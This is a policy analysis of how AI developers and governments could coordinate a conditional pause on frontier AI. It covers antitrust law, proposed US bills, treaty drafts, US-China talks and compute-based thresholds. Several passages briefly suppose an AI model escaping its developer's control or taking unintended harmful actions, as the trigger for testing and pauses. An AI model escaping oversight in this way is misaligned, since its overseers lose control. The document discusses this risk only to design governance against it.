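| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| Pausing requirement | A regulator | The regulator | None for obeying the law |

Without a new law, the legally safest option is for developers to make independent commitments without discussing them with each other, as Alaga and Schuett suggested, but this also gives rivals the least assurance. Alaga and Schuett thought that separate agreements with a third party would probably avoid the antitrust problem, though they noted that they weren't antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident about a shared auditor, because each company would still be promising to stop when a competitor's model failed. He thinks the developers would have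 a better case if the auditor were independent and used objective tests that left it no discretion.

Conditional offers like Anthropic's are harder to classify. A company may lawfully stop after seeing that its rivals have stopped, because courts have held that following competitors' moves isn't by itself an agreement. But a company that says "we would pause if you did" is inviting a reply, and if a rival says yes, the two may have made an agreement.

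OpenAI's commitment to assist a rival has a similar problem. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but Felstead thinks a deal to help the rival might be an illegal agreement to limit output.

Developers have a lot to lose even if they would eventually win in court. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their damages, consumers can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government chooses not to. Agreements that restrict competition can also be void under European Union law.

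### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day it appeared, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites the employees' July letter as an early sign of coordination. A plaintiff might use a researchers' pledge in the same way if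 senior staff signed it.

The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The companies can argue that they never agreed on anything definite. None of the four leaders said in September how much his company would slow down, or when. Such vague statements gave rivals little assurance, but the vagueness should help the companies in court. A pausing agreement with a clear trigger and a penalty would be much easier to challenge. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled.

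### A waiver, guidance or neither

In his September essay, Amodei had already asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman saw no need to wait for a waiver. Both may be right, since a company can invite evaluators in or publish test results on its own but needs its competitors to negotiate a joint slowdown. The waiver Amodei described would cover conversations, but not necessarily an agreement to stop.

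AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase suggests that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition. In September, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request a ruse.

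Some senators were more receptive. Earlier in 2026, they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, at least for a time (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) survey in November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that accepting safety as an excuse would lead them to accept other political goals too. At least one was open to an exemption, because explicit coordination without one might gradually weaken competition rules.

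Several experts suggested that developers ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department describes how it might respond to a company's plan. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing options allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

The Justice Department and the FTC could also include safety in their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024 and were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines had a safe harbor for companies that together held no more than 20 percent of a market, a limit too low to help the leading AI developers. Guidelines also describe only what the agencies will do, so subscribers could still sue.

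Congress could protect developers more firmly. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. However, it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so it probably covers joint safety testing but not a pause. Felstead suggests adding an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

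The Law Reform Institute drafted a different exemption in 2025, for companies that exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. It would protect a developer that told its rivals about a failed test. It is less clear whether the exemption would protect the rivals if they all stopped work in response.

### Laws that would require developers to stop

A law that requires developers to stop avoids the antitrust problem, because developers who obey it aren't conspiring. It also partly serves the purpose of an assurance contract, since every developer it covers knows the same rule binds its competitors.

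By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill that would have set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, partly to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. It is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards.

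Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. But requiring approval for release doesn't by itself stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally to build the next one.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a pacing law. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be too late if Amodei's September warning about swarms of AI agents is right.

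All three bills would let a regulator enforce the individual part of coordinated pausing by blocking a model that failed its tests. The law's definition of "dangerous" would determine whether the regulator could also block a rival's similar model before anyone had tested it. None of the bills could stop a developer from training a model in China, so preventing that would take a treaty.

Anthropic has supported weaker legislation than its warnings might suggest. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the bill might even make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder. Six weeks later Amodei proposed a law that could block training as well as release, which would go further than the MONITOR Act's approval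 requirement.

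## What would a conditional pause between states look like?

An American law could not stop Chinese developers, so researchers have drafted agreements that would cover both countries. Neither government has taken up any of them. The main drafts are the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a 2026 scenario called Plan A, and an agreement to halt work toward superintelligence.

All three need at least the United States and China to take part, but only one is clearly reciprocal. In a reciprocal pause, one country's duty to stop depends on whether the other has stopped. A treaty can also work like a national law, with the same duties for every member. A member that ignores those duties is punished, but the others must still follow them.

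### A treaty that acts on failed audits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and puts forward a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Earlier proposals set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the threshold has to be revised regularly. One draft would have governments meet at least once a year to do this, while other researchers think it may need revising every couple of months.

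Government safety institutes would test any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, governments would have to make sure work on the model paused.

Scholefield and colleagues describe the institutes as a network with authority to pause development, but their detailed provisions leave enforcement to the states. If American testers found a Chinese model too dangerous, only the Chinese government could stop its development. The Americans might not get to test it, because tests that need deep access and security clearances may have to take place in the developer's own country. Each institute would then have to accept the others' results. A government that wanted to protect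 its leading developer could appoint lenient testers, just as a company could look for a lenient auditor under coordinated pausing. China had no official safety institute when the proposal came out, although researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that did similar work.

Governments could also disagree about what a test result means. Luca Righetti, whose work the review discusses, points out that a model that can answer biology questions can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. He suggests tests that would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make one with the model's help. Rival governments would need evidence at least that strong, since each might suspect the other of inventing a danger to slow it down.

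Under the treaty, a pause would depend on a finding about a particular model. If an American model failed, the United States would have to pause it even if no Chinese developer had paused anything. By signing, China would assure the United States only that Chinese models faced the same rules.

Scholefield and colleagues favor attracting other countries with trade and a share of AI's benefits. In one scheme they discuss, countries that meet common standards would restrict trade in AI products with countries that don't. Their treaty would also require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much compute each uses. That would make it harder for a developer in a non-member country to train a large model on chips rented from a member country.

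### A halt that needs no trigger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit training compute and track AI chips from the start, rather than wait for a failed test. The limits would last until developers could build superintelligence safely.

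In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty of this kind, MIRI's Aaron Scher proposed an international body to monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text, would have an agency called the ISIA authorize AI development. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No agency could safely test whether an AI had that ability, so the ISIA would have to rely on limits that apply much earlier in development.

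MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that verification might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

A country that stays out is a greater threat to this agreement than to the audit treaty, because a single superintelligence built anywhere would defeat the agreement's purpose. Scher considered sanctions and even the destruction of infrastructure as responses to violations. These threats might deter a small country, but they are much harder to carry out against China or the United States. The agreement would therefore depend heavily on both governments believing that superintelligence would be fatal. A government that believed this would want to stop a cheating rival, but it would gain nothing by racing too, so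 it would hold back whether or not its rival did.

### Plan A

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that earlier wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the plan described in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The whole world then stops new training runs, though data centers probably continue to run existing models, and research resumes after a long negotiation. The pause is not permanent because a permanent one would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades. A longer pause would also give secret projects more time to succeed.

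Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would inspect each other's licensed data centers to check whether the other was defecting. Research would be open to view. As a last resort, each country could destroy the other's AI computing power, but it would have to expect to lose its own in return.

There would be no global regulator. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said the deal would start with the United States and China and later include all the major AI and chip-making countries.

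In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this because they judge a model's safety by studying it before anyone uses it. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, a practice becomes illegal everywhere once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe.

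*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review that quotes this passage, objects that each country would give its greatest rival the power to wreck a growing part of its economy, with no procedure for making decisions or resolving disagreements before that happened. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought open research and mutual deterrence would be a significant improvement even if governments had to muddle through case by case.

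The reviewer's answer, which is harder to dismiss, is that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show each side whether the other has launched its missiles. No comparable signal exists for a dangerous advance in AI, and experts would disagree about whether such an advance had happened. A country that depended less on AI chips might also gain by destroying everyone's. If losing them would cost the United States 10 percent of its economy and China 4 percent, China's threat to destroy them would be more believable than the American one, and American negotiators would know this before they signed.

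Plan A is the only one of the three drafts with clearly reciprocal restraint. Each country can stop because it can see that the other has stopped, and in the 2031 example China's ban depends on a matching American one.

| Draft | What starts the pause | Who decides | Other countries | Reciprocal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Testers find an unacceptable risk in a model above the compute threshold | Safety institutes judge; governments enforce | Trade and shared benefits encourage them to join | No; members must pause their own dangerous models |
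| MIRI's agreement, 2025 | The agreement itself | An international body | One holdout could defeat the purpose; possible penalties for violators include sanctions and destroying infrastructure | No; all members observe the limits |
| Plan A, 2026 | The United States and China agree to stop and declare their compute | Governments, by bargaining | Major AI and chip-making countries join later | Yes |

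Negotiators would still have to settle how many countries must join before a pause takes effect and on what terms a member could leave.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

American officials have given two reasons for not slowing down. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side in AI talks with China, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, quoted the remark. Five days later, after Amodei's first essay on pacing, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

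If China paused, Bessent's reason would disappear, so he describes something like a stag hunt. Trump's reason would remain, because someone who thinks the winner takes everything would want to keep going while the other side paused. A Chinese offer to stop might therefore persuade Bessent but not Trump.

China's foreign ministry neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He was more forthcoming the next day, saying that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly countries had to improve their precautions against losing control of it, as Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) reported. China had just published version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework.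 Guo added that a few countries or companies couldn't solve the problem alone and that the UN should be the main channel. That fits poorly with Plan A, which starts as a deal between two governments.

Chinese state media were more hostile. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips. Chinese experts quoted in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) thought that Americans who wanted to slow AI down and those who didn't both wanted to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with its own reasons to spread that view. The suspicion is still an obstacle, because a Chinese leader who shared it would see any American proposal for a pause as an attempt to keep China behind.

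Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xi said AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). Trump wanted everything in AI development to stay "exactly as it is", according to the German translation of his words in n-tv's *China und USA richten Hotline für KI-Vorfälle ein* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

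The incident channel lets each government warn the other, but a warning doesn't require anyone to stop anything. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Bessent expected the November dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

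When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements but said American labs still had to keep their lead.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His call matches Beijing's stated preference for working through the UN. But such a framework need not include a pause, and one that every country can accept may require less of the two leading powers than they could require of each other.

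### Should American restraint depend on China's?

The main argument for making American restraint conditional is that the US couldn't regain a lead once it lost it. ABC News reported that Amodei thinks America and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead. A conditional offer also gives China a reason to stop, whereas an unconditional American pause would let it benefit without doing anything in return.

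But a strict condition lets Beijing block an American pause by refusing to stop. If an American model is likely to escape its developer's control, it is no safer because a Chinese company is building one too. The condition also makes sense only if somebody finds out whether China would agree to it. Bessent spoke as though China had already refused, but Guo's answers a week later left the question open. The Center for American Progress argued that it would be foolish not to test the diplomatic opening, given how fast AI was advancing.

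Kokotajlo now favors having the United States regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match its rules, which fits Lifland's case for moving early. How much the United States would risk by going first depends on the size of its lead, which the critical review of Plan A puts at perhaps eight months. With that lead, it could stop for three months and still be five months ahead even if China didn't slow down, but the same pause would use up a three-month lead.

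The United States could limit that loss by pausing for a short, fixed period and extending the pause only if China matched it. This would also answer Bessent's objection better than an open-ended pause would, because the United States would learn before its lead ran out whether China was willing to stop. It wouldn't satisfy anyone who shares Trump's view that only winning matters.

### Could chip controls continue during a pause?

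Amodei called for cooperation with China on pacing and for continued restrictions on selling it cutting-edge chips and chipmaking equipment. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question in Beijing is what cooperation would look like if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to compute.

If the restrictions keep Chinese developers further behind, American developers can slow down and spend longer on safety without losing the lead, even before any agreement. According to Fudan University, Anthropic warned in May that Chinese labs could narrow the gap to only a few months by exploiting loopholes in the controls, using foreign data centers and copying American models' abilities on a large scale.

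During a pause, the restrictions mostly affect who is ahead when it ends. Suppose the United States has 10 units of AI computing power and adds 5 a year, while China has 2 and adds 1. After two years without training, the United States has 20 and China has 4, so the gap has doubled from 8 to 16. If the United States instead lifts the restrictions at the start of the pause and China can also add 5 units a year, China ends with 12. The gap is still 8, but the United States now has less than twice China's computing power, down from five times.

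China could reasonably complain that a pause with the restrictions in place would prepare the United States to win the next race, while the United States could complain that lifting them would help China catch up. Both countries could instead freeze their stock of chips, which would preserve the original gap, but chipmakers would lose sales and China would have to accept staying behind.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a similar objection to Plan A. The plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Friedman reports that even the people who proposed the plan give it low odds.

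Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip China can buy with a license, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips. Offering more H200s might therefore win little in a negotiation. But Bessent also thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind, in which case access to better American ones could be worth a lot to Beijing.

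Negotiators may find it hard to keep chips out of the talks anyway. In May, trade officials were handling most AI issues between the two governments, so Fudan University expected the dialogue to lean toward export controls. This makes it easier to trade chips for restraint, though Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that could copy and overtake it.

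### Why each side would rather go second

The United States risks losing its lead for good if it stops first. If China does, perhaps at the request of a rival it suspects of trying to contain it, it falls further behind. Chinese officials could also argue that the chip controls have already slowed China down and that it is America's turn to slow down.

Under Plan A, the first country to declare its data centers shows its rival which sites to watch and, if the deal collapses, which to destroy. The two governments could exchange lists simultaneously so that neither has to go first, but neither could be sure that the other's list was complete.

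A government can look weak just by proposing talks. Asia Times (2026) reports that when the two governments were planning their September meeting, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

The Plan A author who replied to the critical review thought that the country falling behind would have more reason to want a deal. The leader would have less reason to agree. The reviewer doubts that China expects to fall behind, since it leads in electricity production, industrial robots and many other technologies. If both governments expect to win, neither will concede much for a pause. They are most likely to agree when each seriously fears losing, or fears an accident that would hurt both.

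### Smaller steps that each side could match

Some researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' review think a treaty isn't feasible for now and expect progress through nonbinding agreements and shared norms. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI seems to be an example of this. Starting with a ban on the most dangerous uses, as Amodei suggests, would be another modest step.

Exchanging testing methods would prepare for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which works only if each country trusts the other's test results. The incident channel could support a small conditional pause if the two governments added a rule about what to do after an alert. For example, if an American model escaped its developer's control, both countries could stop work on similar models until they understood why. They would have to agree in advance on what counted as a serious incident, and a government might hide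 one to avoid stopping its own developers.

Each of these steps requires little sacrifice, which makes agreement easier but provides little evidence of whether either country would accept a real slowdown. A month-long halt to each country's largest training run, with inspectors from the other side present, would be better evidence. Both countries would lose a month of progress, but the gap between them would barely change if both complied. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

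## Should a pause start at a number of signatories or a share of computing power?

A pause between only the United States and China could start when both had agreed to it. With more members, negotiators have to decide who must join before it starts. They can require a minimum number of members or a minimum combined share of something such as computing power, or they can name the parties that must join. Many treaties combine a number with a share. The choice determines who can block the pause by staying out, and so who can demand concessions for joining.

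### How such rules have worked in treaties

| Treaty | Who had to join before it took effect | Adopted | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 countries | 2017 | 2021 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 countries, including industrialized ones with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 1997 | 2005 |
| Ballast Water Management Convention | 30 countries with 35% of the world's merchant shipping tonnage | 2004 | 2017 |
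| Paris Agreement | 55 countries with 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | 2015 | 2016 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 countries on a list | 1996 | Not in force |

Counting signatories is the easiest rule to apply, but it gives every country the same weight. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect with no nuclear-armed members. One draft treaty to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries with no frontier developers could bring it into force.

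To prevent this, Kyoto also required its members to include industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States had produced about 36 percent and Russia about 17 percent, so at first neither could block the treaty alone. After President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, the remaining countries could reach 55 percent only with Russia, which gave Russia a veto. Enough countries had joined by May 2002, but they had to wait for Russia until November 2004. Before Russia joined, other governments let it count more of its forests toward its target, and the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

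The Paris Agreement used the same two numbers but counted the whole world's emissions. China and the United States, which together produced about 38 percent of them, joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later, less than a year after its adoption. The other countries could have reached 55 percent without either of them. The rule was only part of the reason the agreement took effect so quickly. Joining also required little, because each country sets its own target, and governments were hurrying to finish before the American presidential election.

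The shipping convention deals with ballast water, which ships carry for balance and which can spread invasive species. More than 30 countries had joined by 2012, but they lacked the required tonnage until Finland joined in September 2016 and raised their share of world tonnage to 35.14 percent. Several ratifications in 2015 had seemed to meet the requirement, but the International Maritime Organization checked the figures and found them slightly short. The convention counts each country's current fleet, which changes as owners build, scrap and re-register ships, whereas Kyoto used fixed figures from 1990. Owners can also register ships in Panama or Liberia and run them from somewhere else, so a country's tonnage may be a poor guide to who controls the ships.

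The test ban can't enter into force until all 44 countries on its list ratify it. Nine are missing: India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; the United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but didn't ratify; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Seven of the nine have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to. A rule that only required a certain number of ratifications would have brought the treaty into force years ago, but without the countries whose tests it was most important to stop. The treaty has also had some influence without being in force, since only North Korea announced a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025.

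### Eight developers and three rules

The best public figures on who uses AI computing power come from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five American developers was using in December 2025. It converts their different chips into the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, with the same total computing power.

The estimates don't cover Chinese developers. Suppose, for example, there are three Chinese frontier developers and each uses the equivalent of 200,000 H100s.

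| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 25.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 23.5% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 17.7% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 14.8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 9.1% |
| Each Chinese developer (assumed) | 200,000 | None | 3.0% |

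A pause could start when any six of the eight developers sign, when signers use 80 percent of the group's compute, or when both are true.

| Who signs | Six of eight | 80% of compute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five American developers | No | Yes (91%) | No |
| All five and one Chinese developer | Yes | Yes (94%) | Yes |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta | No | Yes (82%) | No |
| Everyone except OpenAI | Yes | No (74%) | No |
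| Everyone except Anthropic | Yes | Yes (82%) | Yes |
| Everyone except OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Yes | No (51%) | No |

Under the head count, no single developer can block the pause, but any three can together. The pause could start while the two developers with the most compute kept training. Under the 80 percent rule, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each block the pause alone, while the three Chinese developers can't block it even together.

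The double rule preserves OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's vetoes. It also gives the Chinese developers a joint veto, because the five American companies alone cannot meet the requirement of six signatories. Of the three rules, it is closest to Anthropic's offer of June 2026, which required developers in more than one country to stop.

A head count also depends on who qualifies as a frontier developer. If the agreement admitted two small startups and still required only six signatures, the startups, SpaceXAI and the three Chinese developers could start the pause with about 18 percent of the compute. Naming the developers in the agreement prevents that, but the list can go out of date. A list written at the time of the 2023 open letter would have left out DeepSeek, which didn't exist yet.

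### A veto within the margin of error

Measurement errors can change who has a veto under the 80 percent rule. Anthropic would gain one if it used about 1.38 million H100 equivalents instead of 1.19 million, with the other figures unchanged, and both numbers are well within Epoch AI's range. Meta would also have a veto at the top of its range, and Google DeepMind would lose its veto at the bottom of its range. Only OpenAI keeps a veto throughout its range, though narrowly at the bottom.

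Uncertainty about each developer's share of computing power is hard to avoid because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on electricity capacity and spending, with some guesswork (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Members of a pause could give an auditor better figures, but a developer near the boundary would have a reason to dispute the count.

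A contract can also change who holds a veto. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If nothing else had changed since December, the deal would raise Anthropic's share to 22 percent and give it a veto.

A company could also end up in Russia's position under Kyoto. If Meta refused to sign, the other seven would have 85 percent of the compute. SpaceXAI, which had no veto before, could then block the pause by refusing too, because the remaining six would have only 76 percent. It might ask for large concessions in return for signing.

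### Which compute should count?

The example measures each share against the eight developers' combined compute. They could not meet a rule requiring 80 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were probably running at the end of 2025. The five American developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million, or 38 percent. Much of the rest is used to run other companies' models or to recommend posts and advertisements on social media.

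Counting chips by owner would bring in different companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so together they would still fall short of an 80 percent threshold. Google alone owned roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so the threshold couldn't be met without it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips and would hardly count, even though a pause is mainly meant to stop developers like them. Counting tonnage has the same weakness when a ship is registered outside its owner's country.

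Ownership is a better measure if cloud companies will help enforce the pause. Owners of 71 percent of the world's compute could refuse to rent chips for training above the limit, leaving outsiders with at most 29 percent. An agreement could therefore count developers by the compute they use and require the main cloud companies to sign separately.

Another drawback of using total compute is that much of it serves customers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest to run its products. That leaves about 870,000 H100 equivalents for research and training. If Meta, which has fewer paying customers for its models, used 80 percent of its compute for research and training, it would have almost as much, about 800,000, despite using far less compute overall.

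Research compute better measures what a member gives up in a pause, but total compute better measures what a member could do by cheating, because the member might switch chips from serving customers to a secret training run. Whoever writes an 80 percent rule has to specify which of the two it counts. Research compute is harder to check, since an outsider can estimate a data center's power supply more easily than they can tell what its chips are doing.

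The rule also needs a date for measuring compute. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose the signers hold 82 percent of the compute when signing opens. If their compute grows 2.5 times over the next year while everyone else's triples, their share falls to 79 percent and the pause can't start, even though nobody has withdrawn. Using figures from one fixed date, as Kyoto did, avoids this but gives too little weight to a developer that grows quickly afterward.

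### An 80 percent rule that leaves out China

Negotiators might prefer to count countries because governments can pass laws that bind every developer in their territory. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, reported that the American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

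With these shares, an 80 percent threshold gives a veto to the United States but not to China. If every country except China joined, the pause could start with 90 percent of the world's compute while Chinese developers kept training. Bessent gave this outcome as his reason for not pausing. Giving China a veto would require a threshold above 90 percent, which would also let any other group of countries with a tenth of the world's compute block the pause.

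Whether an agreement counts chips or computing power matters almost as much as the threshold it sets. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, Yam News reported, but a much smaller share of computing power because many of its chips are weaker. With an 85 percent threshold, China could block a pause if the agreement counted chips, but not if it counted computing power.

Some of China's chips don't appear in official records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, but the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Depending on where in that range it falls, China would hold about 8 to 15 percent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide.

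The evidence for smuggling is indirect but comes from several sources. Epoch AI draws on contracts, photographs of chips in China and journalists' interviews with traders. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. A government that had obtained chips this way would be reluctant to declare them, even if doing so would give it more influence over when the pause began.

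Inspectors couldn't determine shares of computing power by counting only the largest data centers, because they would miss much of the compute at smaller sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 of the largest AI data centers, including some still under construction, have compute equal to only about 27 percent of the total in use worldwide.

The simplest solution is to name the United States and China as countries that must join, and use a share of computing power for everyone else. Either country could then block the pause indefinitely, as any of the 44 countries on the test ban's list can block that treaty. But getting two countries to join is much easier than getting 44, and neither government is likely to accept a long pause without the other anyway.

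### Capable developers with little compute

The gap between the United States and China suggests that a developer with few chips can still do much harm, although every compute rule assumes it can't. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts American compute at roughly seven times China's but the American lead at only six to nine months.

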